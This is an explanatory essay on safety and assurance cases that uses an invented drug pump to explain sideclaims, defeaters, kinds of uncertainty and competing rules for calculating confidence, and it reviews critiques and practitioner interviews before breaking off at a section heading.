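# Confidence in Safety Cases and the Defects No Test Has Revealed

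## What is a safety case, and what can it leave out?

A safety case is an argument, built up in steps from evidence, that people can use a system for a stated purpose with acceptably little risk of harm. Engineers write safety cases for things such as nuclear protection systems, military equipment and medical devices, and an assessor reads the case before the system goes into service. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments for any critical property, such as security or reliability. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) says the idea that developers should supply an argument explaining how the design and the tests together ensure safety dates from the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to structure the argument as explicit claims supported by evidence.

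Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that assessors review the developers' case rather than rebuild it, although they may commission their own analyses. Assessors can therefore miss a hazard that the developers overlooked, which is why omissions matter so much.

### The parts of a case

An infusion pump pushes fluid, usually carrying a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. To reduce recalls and injuries, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) that manufacturers submit their safety information as a safety case. The problems most often reported to the agency include software errors, mistakes in use, broken components, battery and alarm failures, and the delivery of too much or too little fluid.

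The example here is an invented drug pump with invented test figures. The top claim of its safety case, which everything else in the case supports, is that the pump is adequately safe for giving drugs to adults on a general hospital ward. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, but this one is too broad to check directly, so the team splits it into subclaims, one for each hazard on a list. Each subclaim states that the risk from its hazard is acceptably low. The hazards are delivering too much drug, delivering too little, air in the line, and a stoppage without an alarm.

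The team keeps splitting each claim until it is narrow enough to check against evidence. For overdose, the evidence is a test campaign. A computer generates 10,000 infusion programs at random, a rig runs each one on the pump, and a scale weighs the fluid that comes out. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run passes or fails, is a script that checks whether every hour's total is within 5% of the programmed amount. All 10,000 runs pass.

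That result can support two claims, which Bloomfield and Rushby insist on keeping separate. The first is a claim about what was measured, that the pump stayed within 5% in 10,000 runs on the bench. The second is the useful claim, that the pump will not overdose patients on a ward. Someone has to justify inferring the second from the first, and much of what can go wrong with a safety case goes wrong in that step.

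The move is sound only if the oracle is sound, the testers followed the procedure, and the software on the bench is the software that ships. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby call a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be sound a sideclaim. The step from the individual hazards to the top claim also has a sideclaim, that the list contains every hazard and that the team has considered them in combination as well as singly. The team can support a sideclaim with evidence or leave it as an assumption, which is a claim they accept without further argument, for example that nurses enter the rate in millilitres per hour.

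In logic a sideclaim works exactly like a subclaim. The full form of the step is

(sideclaim and all subclaims) imply the parent claim,

so if the sideclaim is false, every subclaim can be true and the top claim can still fail. The pump might control each of its listed hazards perfectly and kill a patient through one that is missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a team might support the completeness of a hazard list with evidence that it applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis diligently. This is reasonable, and it may be the best evidence available, but it is evidence about how people searched. Whether they missed anything is a separate matter.

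### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed taking the reasons for trusting the tests, the hazard list and the design documents out of the safety argument. Their safety argument contains only claims about the system and how its design controls each hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. In the pump case, "the flow limiter stops an overdose" belongs to the safety argument, and "the testers used the right version of the software" belongs to the confidence argument.

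They complained that safety-case writers included anything that might bear on safety. Cases grew long and rambling, writers left out necessary steps without noticing, and reviewers struggled to find the weak steps. Their remedy ties every piece of the confidence argument to a marked point in the safety argument. Each point marks a step from subclaims to a claim, a piece of context such as a hazard list, or a use of evidence. There, the confidence argument must show that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the team has identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are too small to cause concern.

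Hawkins and colleagues call such an uncertainty an assurance deficit, which they define as "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". The missing evidence could either support the safety claim or undermine it. In their example, nobody has analysed the source code for infinite loops. An analysis might confirm that the code always returns a value, or it might find a loop. Listing deficits narrows an otherwise boundless search for counter-evidence.

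A team can respond to a deficit in four ways. It can change the design, for instance by adding a mechanical flow limiter to the pump because nobody can show that the software alone is good enough. It can restrict use, such as by keeping the pump off wards for newborns. It can add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument. Or it can gather more evidence for the confidence argument, such as wider test coverage. It cannot close every deficit, and Hawkins and colleagues judge those that remain by how likely it is that significant counter-evidence exists and how much it would weaken the rest of the argument.

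Their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump worn by a patient, shows how fragile such judgments can be. One deficit is that patients might alter their pumps, so that the design document no longer describes the device in use. The argument for tolerating this is that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The second reason is stronger, because a lack of reports is only as reliable as the reporting. The FDA found that manufacturers had filed some infusion pump problems as "unknown", many of which later analyses traced to the design.

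There is little evidence that separating confidence arguments from the core argument improves safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues claim that it makes the case clearer and the core argument smaller, but they base this on preliminary experience. They also concede that a large case may have room for confidence arguments on selected points only, and choosing those points creates another chance to leave something out. Assurance 2.0 keeps the conditions inside the main argument, as sideclaims. Writing the conditions down matters more than which of the two layouts is used.

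### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some doubts about the pump would persist even if its makers understood it completely. Air sensors fail now and then, and nobody can know which ones will fail this year. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* as uncertainty in the world. Their example is the number of sensors that fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, concerns what people know, such as whether the bench tests show conclusively how the pump will behave on the ward. A second sensor reduces aleatoric uncertainty and better evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty, but neither kind ever falls to zero.

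Epistemic uncertainty was central to the Challenger accident of 1986. The space shuttle broke up after rubber seals in a booster failed in the cold. According to *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018), analysts had plotted how the seals performed on earlier, warmer launches but had no data for low temperatures. Even if they had carefully computed a failure rate from those launches, it would have applied only to launches in warm weather.

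Leong also warns against confusing risk with confidence. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Confidence is how strongly the assessor believes that a claim is true, including a claim about risk. If a distinguished engineer carries out the pump's hazard analysis, an assessor has reason to be more confident in its findings about how dangerous the pump is, but the engineer's reputation doesn't make the pump any safer.

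A decision about risk depends on both the claimed failure rate and the confidence in that claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that nobody can assess risk properly without putting a number on confidence. For example, suppose the assessor is 99% confident in the case's claim that the pump's air sensor misses at most one dangerous bubble in 10,000, but the sensor might miss one in ten if the claim is wrong. The assessor's overall probability of a miss is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. This is about eleven times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

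Bloomfield and Rushby mention one possible way to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate, which is to put the aleatoric part inside the claim, as the sensor's miss rate, and assess the epistemic part from outside, as confidence in that claim. Some theories connect the two. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a theory that links the probability that a system has no faults to its reliability. Confidence in a whole argument is harder to calculate because it depends on how the claims support one another.

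### Three kinds of gap

Epistemic uncertainty can be divided further into what people know they do not know and what they do not know they do not know. Leong found that, in existing practice, analysts tend to ignore the unknown uncertainties and rarely track the known ones well. A safety case needs a finer division, because tests can expose some unknown defects but not others. Three defects in the invented pump show the difference.

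The battery gauge reads too high once the battery is more than two years old. Nobody has established this, but the team knows that it tested only new batteries and has written in the case that the gauge's accuracy with old ones is unmeasured. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this doubt a defeater, which is a reason to think that a claim is false or that the argument for it fails. If the team accepts the doubt without removing it, they would call it a residual doubt. A recorded doubt may get attention, but it can also be ignored. Before the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which by Leong's count killed 165 of the 226 people on board, a safety audit had concluded that the fire-fighting system needed deeper analysis, but nobody carried it out. Leong claims only that better tracking would have made the concern harder to ignore, not that it would have prevented the disaster.

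The pump also has a timing error that the team doesn't know about. If a nurse changes the rate during the last second of a dose, the pump delivers the dose twice. A double dose would take the hourly total far outside the 5% limit, so the oracle would fail the run. The random programs do include rate changes, but none of the 10,000 made one during the last second of a dose. More runs of the same kind would probably find the error eventually.

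The last defect is a surge. When the tube kinks for a few minutes the motor keeps pushing, and pressure builds up behind the kink. When a nurse straightens the tube, the fluid held back enters the patient within seconds, which with a strong drug can be fatal. The tests might be unable to reveal this for any of three reasons:

- The rig never kinks the tube, so the situation does not arise on the bench.
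- The rig does kink the tube, but the oracle checks hourly totals. The surge makes up for the stoppage, the total comes out right, and the run passes.
- It has not occurred to anyone on the team that a freed kink could cause an overdose, so the hazard is missing from the list and from every test that the team derived from the list.

The timing error and the surge are both unknown unknowns in the sense that the safety case mentions neither. Another 100,000 clean runs would be good grounds for thinking the timing error less likely, but not the surge. Test evidence can also mislead, according to Hawkins and colleagues, if testers depart from the procedure, test the wrong version, or corrupt the results between collection and analysis. More runs would not help with these either if the same mistake affects the whole campaign.

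Oracles deserve particular suspicion, because a bad one can miss failures and leave a clean test record. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an oracle that engineers validated extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is no evidence of how the oracle judges the changed ones.

The kind of gap a defect falls into depends on the test campaign as well as the defect. Ordinary testing can find the surge if the team kinks the tube on the rig and has the oracle check the flow every ten seconds. But the team is likely to make those changes only if someone already suspects that something like a surge could happen, and that suspicion has to come from outside the tests.

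### Two meanings of residual risk

In safety engineering, residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that could still occur after all safety measures are in place. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to doubts that a team has decided to accept. For each doubt, the team must show that the likelihood of having wrongly accepted it, combined with the worst consequence, falls below a threshold of concern. For the battery gauge, the team must ask how likely the gauge is to mislead nurses when batteries are old, and what happens to a patient whose pump stops without warning.

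Software testers use the same words more narrowly, for the probability that the next test input reveals something new. *STADS* (2018) compares testing to discovering species, where a species may be a bug. Its discovery probability *U(n)* is the chance that, after *n* automatically generated inputs, input *n* + 1 reveals a new species. If testing has found no vulnerability, a low value gives statistical grounds for believing that no detectable one exists, but it doesn't rule out vulnerabilities that the testing can't detect. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same quantity as the probability that an attacker, with no more resources than the assessor and no better a tool for generating inputs, finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed. The paper envisages certificates that state clearly when such a guarantee holds.

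Without those conditions, readers can seriously misread the figure. Suppose the pump's testers estimate a discovery probability of one in 10,000, and the manufacturer prints "residual risk: 1 in 10,000" on the first page of the case. This is the chance that one more run on the same rig, with the same program generator and the same oracle, shows a new kind of failure, but a hospital will take it for the chance that the pump harms a patient. The surge adds nothing to the figure, however many patients a surge would injure, and neither does the battery gauge, because the rig has only new batteries. Severity doesn't affect the figure either, so a 6% excess of salt water and a double dose of morphine each count as one new failure. The figure can also make a pump seem more dangerous than it is. A pump whose tests keep finding new but harmless faults has a high residual risk in the testers' sense,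 but may never hurt anyone.

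## How is confidence calculated from evidence and assumptions?

An assessor may know how far to trust each piece of evidence in a safety case and still not know how far to trust the top claim. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published rules for calculating confidence in the top claim, replacing the ones they had previously recommended. They express confidence as a probability and calculate it one step of the argument at a time, from the evidence up to the top claim.

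Assessors calculate confidence last. They must first judge the argument logically sound, meaning that every claim follows from the claims beneath it, and remove each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. If they find a claim they do not believe, they are supposed to stop and have the case repaired. The numbers therefore describe how strongly the assessors believe claims they have already accepted.

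Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly for trade-offs. Some safety standards require less rigour where a failure would do less harm, as the aircraft software standard DO-178C does with its levels A to E, and a team can use numbers to show how much confidence it loses by saving effort. Verbal descriptions of confidence can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in an official assessment differently, and the confusion contributed to the invasion's failure.

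### From a measurement to a useful claim

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a team wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in service, such as debugging instructions that someone switched off but left in. Such code is dangerous because a fault may switch it on again. The team tests the program against its requirements and records how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. The measured claim is that the tests reached the specified coverage, and the useful claim is that there is no unreachable code. Confidence in the measured claim is normally 1, because it only describes the recorded results, although an assessor who distrusts the records can enter a lower figure.

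Before accepting the step from the measured claim to the useful one, the assessor asks how well the evidence discriminates between a world in which the useful claim is true and one in which it is false. One way to express this is Good's measure, after the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here *E* is the measured claim and *C* is the useful one. P(E | C) is the probability of getting this evidence if the useful claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if the useful claim is false. If the two are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence should not change our confidence in *C*, even if it looks impressive.

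The rig cannot reveal the surge in the invented drug pump, so Good's measure of the 10,000 clean runs is 0 for that defect. For the timing error, suppose that one random program in 20,000 changes the rate during the last second of a dose. A pump with the error would then get through 10,000 runs without a failure about 61% of the time. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.61, or about 1.6, so the clean record is weak evidence that the error is absent.

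"Not C" covers every way the claim could be false, so the assessor has to guess how often the tests would pass across all of them, including those nobody has imagined. If the assessor considers only the failures the tests were designed to catch, the evidence will seem to distinguish C from "not C" better than it does.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, ask that the weight of the evidence, as given by Good's measure, cross some threshold, which assessors may judge informally. Once it has, assessors carry P(C | E), the probability that the useful claim is true given the evidence, up the argument instead of Good's measure. The threshold is needed because P(C | E) can be high merely because the assessor was nearly sure of the claim beforehand.

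The assessor then multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim:

confidence in the useful claim = P(C | E) × confidence in the sideclaim

For unreachable code, the sideclaim might be that the team measured coverage on the compiled program rather than on its source code. If the team measured it on the source code, confidence in the sideclaim is 0, and so is the result. If the assessor supports a sideclaim with evidence, they calculate confidence in it by the same rules. If an assumption has no supporting evidence, assessors or subject experts estimate how likely it is to be true.

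Higher up, a step with one subclaim works the same way, with one more factor for the strength of the inference. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the assessor has 80% confidence in the subclaim and 90% in the sideclaim, and the inference preserves 95% of their combined confidence. The parent claim gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%. Multiplying the first two figures gives the probability that the subclaim and sideclaim are both true, provided that learning whether the sideclaim holds would not change the assessor's confidence in the subclaim. If it would, the assessor has to estimate the subclaim's probability given that the sideclaim holds.

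No factor in the product can exceed 1, so confidence in a parent claim can never exceed confidence in its sideclaim. If an assessor is 85% confident that the pump's hazard list is complete, confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 85%, even with perfect evidence about every hazard on the list. Raising that limit requires better grounds for believing that the list is complete.

The multiplication can understate confidence in the pump's safety because it leaves out the chance that a pump with an incomplete hazard list is safe anyway. It can also overstate confidence, because an assumption missing from the case has no factor in the product. Leaving an assumption out has the same effect as being 100% sure of it, unless the assessor adds a separate allowance for unlisted hazards.

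### Why the earlier rules gave way

Most steps in a case have several subclaims, and in the earlier approach of Bloomfield and Rushby the assessor combined them with probability logic. Logically, the parent claim follows only if all the subclaims are true, so the natural choice was the probability that they all are. If the subclaims are independent, this is the product of the confidences. If they might be correlated, the assessor can add up the doubts instead:

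doubt in the parent claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the subclaims

This holds however the claims are correlated, because the chance that at least one of them is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If the sum exceeds 1, the assessor treats it as 1.

Both rules give very low confidence for a large case. With 100 subclaims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, and adding the doubts gives 100%, which leaves no confidence. The results also depend very little on how the argument is built. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use.

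The product rule is at its worst when a team adds a second line of evidence for something it has already shown. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code. The team then runs a static analysis, which examines the program without running it and would give 90% confidence on its own. The product rule multiplies the two figures to get 85.5%, so the extra evidence lowers the team's confidence by almost ten points.

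Bloomfield and Rushby say the difficulty arises because subclaims can be combined for different reasons. Two subclaims may support the same conclusion in different ways, or each may cover a different situation, or one may matter only if the other is true. They argue that a calculation of confidence must distinguish these cases, even though logic requires every subclaim to be true in all of them.

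### Independent evidence, separate situations and chains

The new rules are based on a picture of a rectangle that contains every situation the assessor considers possible, with each situation's area proportional to its probability. Evidence for a claim covers the part of the rectangle where it rules out the ways the claim could be false. The covered share is the assessor's confidence in the claim, and the uncovered share is the doubt.

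Testing covers 95% of the rectangle and static analysis covers 90%. Added together they come to more than the whole, because most of the area is covered twice. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis covers 90% of any region one cares to pick, including the region that testing covers, so the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The area covered at least once is

0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995

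Confidence is easier to calculate from the doubts. Testing leaves 5% doubt, and static analysis leaves 10% of that, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts. It gives 99.5% confidence that there is no unreachable code.

That figure depends on a sideclaim that the two methods are different enough to fail independently. If the assessor is only 90% confident of this, the result is 0.995 × 0.90, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as 89.5%. Even if the team improved both methods until the remaining doubt was one in a million, the result would not exceed 90%.

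This result is odd because 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone. Suppose the sideclaim concerns only independence. If it is false, the test results still stand, and at worst static analysis has only repeated what testing checked. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby give the parent claim the larger of the two confidences, here 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The 89.5% figure is right only if a false sideclaim would invalidate both lines of evidence, for instance because the testers and the analysts both worked on a version of the program that never shipped. An assessor therefore needs to know exactly what a sideclaim covers before multiplying by it.

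Independence matters most when the individual confidences are low. With two subclaims at 49% each, the product of doubts gives a confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anything from 49%, if the subclaims overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all. When the relationship is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions about how the subclaims are related and investigating further if the result changes much.

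Often the subclaims deal with separate situations by design. In their example with two hazards, the team needs three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and another for everything else, including both hazards at once. The assessor judges that 60% of the risk lies with the first hazard alone, 30% with the second alone and 10% with the rest, and has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the respective subclaims. The rule here is a weighted sum:

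0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

With 99% confidence that the three parts are separate and complete, the parent claim gets 89.6%.

The weighted sum is valid if every possible situation belongs to exactly one part and the weights are the probabilities of the parts. It then gives the probability that the system copes with whichever situation arises. But a safety case often makes the stronger claim that the system controls every hazard on the list. That claim cannot be more probable than its least probable part, which here is 80%, so the weighted sum is too high. The old rules were more accurate for this kind of claim.

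Finally, subclaims can form a chain in which each matters only if the ones before it have held. The assessor then multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first and second)

Bloomfield and Rushby re-examine an example from Barrett and colleagues' study of frontier AI safety cases. The parent claim is that the operator will take a dangerous AI function out of service within one week. This requires monitoring to detect every novel cyber attack within a day (48% estimated confidence), a revision procedure to update the safety case within five days of detection (81%), and the operator to take the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%).

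Under the rules available at the time, the doubts summed to more than 1, which left a confidence of 0, while multiplying the three confidence estimates gave 21.8%. The product looked like an approximation because it seemed to require independent subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the later subclaims assume that the earlier ones hold: revision starts from an attack that monitoring has detected, and removal starts from a case that has changed. The estimates are therefore conditional, and 21.8% follows from them exactly, although the estimates themselves are as uncertain as before.

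The wrong rule would have greatly overstated confidence here. A plain average of the three estimates gives 62%, and the product of doubts gives 96%, for a shutdown that on the same estimates will probably fail. Under the chain rule, improving detection has the most to offer, since perfect detection would raise the total to 45%, compared with 39% for perfect removal.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on one step with three subclaims, at confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

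| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, correlations unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Product of confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Conditional chain, with 0.89 for the second given the first and 0.95 for the third given both | 0.761 |
| Separate situations, equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
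| Separate situations, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted sum | 0.865 |
| Same ground, one inside another | Largest confidence | 0.9 |
| Same claim, independent evidence | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The confidences in the three subclaims are the same in every row, but the doubt in the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. A mistake about how the subclaims are related matters far more than small errors in those confidences. That relation is a judgment, so the team should argue for it in the case as carefully as for any other claim.

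### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer methods

Some dependencies are too complex for any single rule. When engineers test software, they derive both the program and the test oracle from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, so the oracle may pass behaviour it should fail. Treating the program's quality and the oracle's quality as independent would hide this dependency.

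A Bayesian network shows such links in a diagram, with a node for each uncertain matter, such as whether the specification is correct, and an arrow wherever one matter affects another. For each node, the assessor supplies a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it. Software then calculates how learning the state of one node should change belief about the others.

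Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for this case with invented numbers. They supposed that the specification is 99% likely to be correct, and that the program is 99% likely to be correct if the specification is, but only 50% likely otherwise. Before any test, the program is about 98.5% likely to be correct. After it passes, the figure is 99.49%, so most of the confidence was there before the test. The test is weaker evidence than the final figure suggests. A correct program passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time, so the ratio in Good's measure is only about 3.

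Exploring the network showed that the problem was partly the oracle's poor quality, which nobody had assessed. They added a node for how testable the specification is, reasoning that a testable specification leads to a better oracle, and allowed testing only when testability was high. The chance that an incorrect program passes fell to 13.33%, and the ratio rose to about 7.5. The evidence had become more than twice as discriminating, but confidence after a pass rose only from 99.49% to 99.85%, a change few readers would notice.

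Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they chose these numbers arbitrarily. They value the network for such "what if" exercises, which show where an argument is weak. Drawing the network takes human insight because its arrows represent dependencies that a safety argument does not record. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise methods that convert an argument into a network automatically, and they recommend networks only for steps with complex dependencies.

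An ordinary probability of 50% may mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For the pump's hazard list, an assessor might put 0.7 on "complete" and 0.1 on "incomplete", and leave 0.2 on "either". The belief that the list is complete is then 0.7, and the plausibility that it is complete is 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that it is incomplete. The gap between belief and plausibility represents how much the assessor does not know.

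The theory has many rules for combining such judgments from several sources, and specialists disagree about which to use. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the approach is plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim. They see no use for it higher in the argument, where they say it is an attempt to settle in one calculation whether the argument is sound, whether it survives challenge and how strong it is.

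### Do the numbers deserve trust?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. Most inventors had supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples that gave implausible ones. To avoid being accused of misusing a method, they changed its inventors' example, weights and inputs as little as they could. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to variation.

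One counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, in which the assessor scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, with the three scores adding up to 1. The top claim is that the team has eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave the case 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 is a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system, which the assessor scores at 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. The evidence for the last hazard is an analysis of how failures could combine to cause it (0.7 sufficient) and a set of test results (0.5 sufficient). The method's rule for independent evidence combines these two scores into about 0.81. Averaging over the 21 hazards with equal weights, as the method's inventors did, gives the top claim a sufficiency score of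 0.801.

Now suppose that the proof for the twentieth hazard is nearly worthless, and the assessor rescores it at 0.05 sufficient and 0.9 insufficient, leaving everything else unchanged. One hazard out of 21 has little influence on an average, so sufficiency for the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, with uncertainty at 0.096. Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact test for accepting a case, but they had rejected one whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. This case would pass, even though there is strong evidence that the team has not dealt with one of the hazards.

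Graydon and Holloway's counterexample to a Bayesian network method by Zhao and colleagues concerns hazards that nobody has listed. In the original example, 85% confidence that the hazard list is complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% increased the result only to 90.0%, and lowering it almost to zero reduced the result only to 86.4%. An assessor using this method could therefore have almost no confidence that the list is complete and still report that the system is probably safe.

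Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method. Their answer is convincing for the hazard list. They multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim, so 90% confidence in the subclaims gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. If confidence in the list were near zero, the result would be near zero too, and assessors would have rejected the argument long before.

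Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the 21 hazards is weaker. They concede that their weighted sum is not very sensitive to one poor subclaim among many, and rely on the earlier check for soundness to catch it, since no assessor would accept a subclaim that the evidence so plainly contradicts. This works for a subclaim at 5%. But suppose 20 hazards are at 99% and one is at 60%, and the assessors, who must answer yes or no, accept the weak one. The average is still 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the logical check does not show when assessors accept one subclaim with less certainty than the others, and say that the numerical assessment will reveal it. The figures for each hazard do reveal it, but a reader who looks only at the overall figure will miss it.

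Their report partly remedies this by keeping the product and the sum of doubts as warning signals. For these 21 hazards the two rules give 49% and 40%, far enough from the recommended figure that a careful assessor would look again. An assessor should therefore never report the weighted sum alone, and if the top claim is that the system controls every hazard, the weighted sum is the wrong figure anyway.

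Graydon and Holloway also objected that averages depend on how finely a team divides its claims. With one subclaim at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Divide the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, and the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural places and each smaller piece of evidence would earn less confidence. Their own weights answer the objection better, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten subclaims share the weight of the original. But then the result depends on weights that someone has to estimate, and Graydon and Holloway complain that such figures have no trustworthy source.

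The critique's main point still stands after the reply. Graydon and Holloway say, without disputing probability theory, that nobody has shown that ordinary safety analysts using these methods on real cases get figures good enough to decide whether a critical system should enter service. They ask whether different people applying a method to the same argument get similar results, whether results stay stable across different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system, and whether low confidence is followed by more accidents.

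Only two of the twelve methods came with a study of people using or judging them. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated argument steps on a five-point scale, and the method's results differed from their ratings by about one point. The students' repeated ratings of the same step also differed by about a point. The inventors had used the same data to tune the method. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but their agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

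Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains derivations and small worked examples, but no trial of this kind. The derivations are sounder than those behind several of the methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim less for the result, since their method puts logical soundness and the search for defeaters first. The calculation is good enough for comparing two versions of an argument or finding its weakest step, but a result of 97% is not enough to justify putting a system into service.

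### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, asked people who work on real cases how they judge them. They invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19, who had worked in system assurance for 16 years on average. The most common industries were cars (nine participants), aviation (seven) and defence (six). Two analysts separately labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic, then met to settle their differences. A finding about a participant counted only if both agreed on the label.

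All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and one had a positive one.

Some participants did not believe the methods give trustworthy results, and feared that managers and regulators would trust a number simply because it was a number. Others thought a figure leaves out too much of what a case contains. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Several doubted that experts could supply reliable inputs. The number of inputs is also a problem. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes, and a Dempster-Shafer method that requires four numbers for every item at the bottom of the argument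 and three for every claim above.

These opinions are evidence of what practitioners will accept, but much weaker evidence of whether the methods work. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Two people had used one. The first was positive, and had found that experts do better when they start from a rough figure, even an arbitrary one, and correct it. The second gave no clear opinion. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

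Bloomfield and Rushby know of this scepticism and hope that simpler calculations in a supporting role will ease it. Their rules omit some of the parameters that other methods require, but someone must still estimate a value for each piece of evidence, each assumption and, for separate situations, each weight. Practitioners may have little use for the final figure anyway. Only six of the 19 said they had used the results of any kind of confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers and other stakeholders.

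The participants did not regard review as sufficient either. One thought that the industry relies on it too much. Another described an organisation that had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it first began to question its own arguments systematically, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around a dozen of which were not easy to fix.

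## How can assessors find doubts that nobody has listed?

Nobody on the invented drug pump's team has thought of the surge, the overdose that follows when a nurse straightens a kinked tube. The safety case cannot account for it until someone asks what happens when a kink comes free. That question may begin as a vague unease about blocked tubes, which the team can investigate once someone has turned it into a specific defeater. Searching for defeaters turns unknown unknowns into listed doubts, but only those that somebody thinks to ask about.

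### Rebutting a claim and undercutting its support

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the support establishes the claim, which may still be true. Writers on safety later added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence, such as a test rig scale that was out of calibration. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, does not find this classification very helpful, but it does give some idea of how much work it may take to resolve a doubt. A sound rebutting defeater often means changing the pump, while an undercutting one may need only better evidence.

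Suppose a nurse reviews the pump's case and attaches a rebutting defeater to the claim that the pump will not overdose patients: "straightening a kinked tube can release a dangerous dose". Bloomfield and Rushby let a claim be true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it challenges, and every claim that rests on it, unsupported. The engineers kink the tube on the rig, read the scale every ten seconds and see the surge. They add a pressure sensor that stops the motor when the tube blocks, and make the motor run backwards to relieve the pressure before it restarts. They repeat the tests with kinks included and find no surge. Bloomfield and Rushby would say the defeater was really a hazard because it forced a change to the pump, so the team also adds it to the hazard list.

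Another reviewer notices that the test report is two weeks older than the software release. She raises an undercutting defeater. If the testers ran an earlier version, their clean record doesn't support the claim about the pump that ships, though that pump may still be safe. The team compares the digital fingerprints of the two versions and finds that they match, which refutes the defeater and leaves the argument unchanged.

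Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping both defeaters in the case as commentary, because later reviewers may have the same worries.

### Counting resolved defeaters
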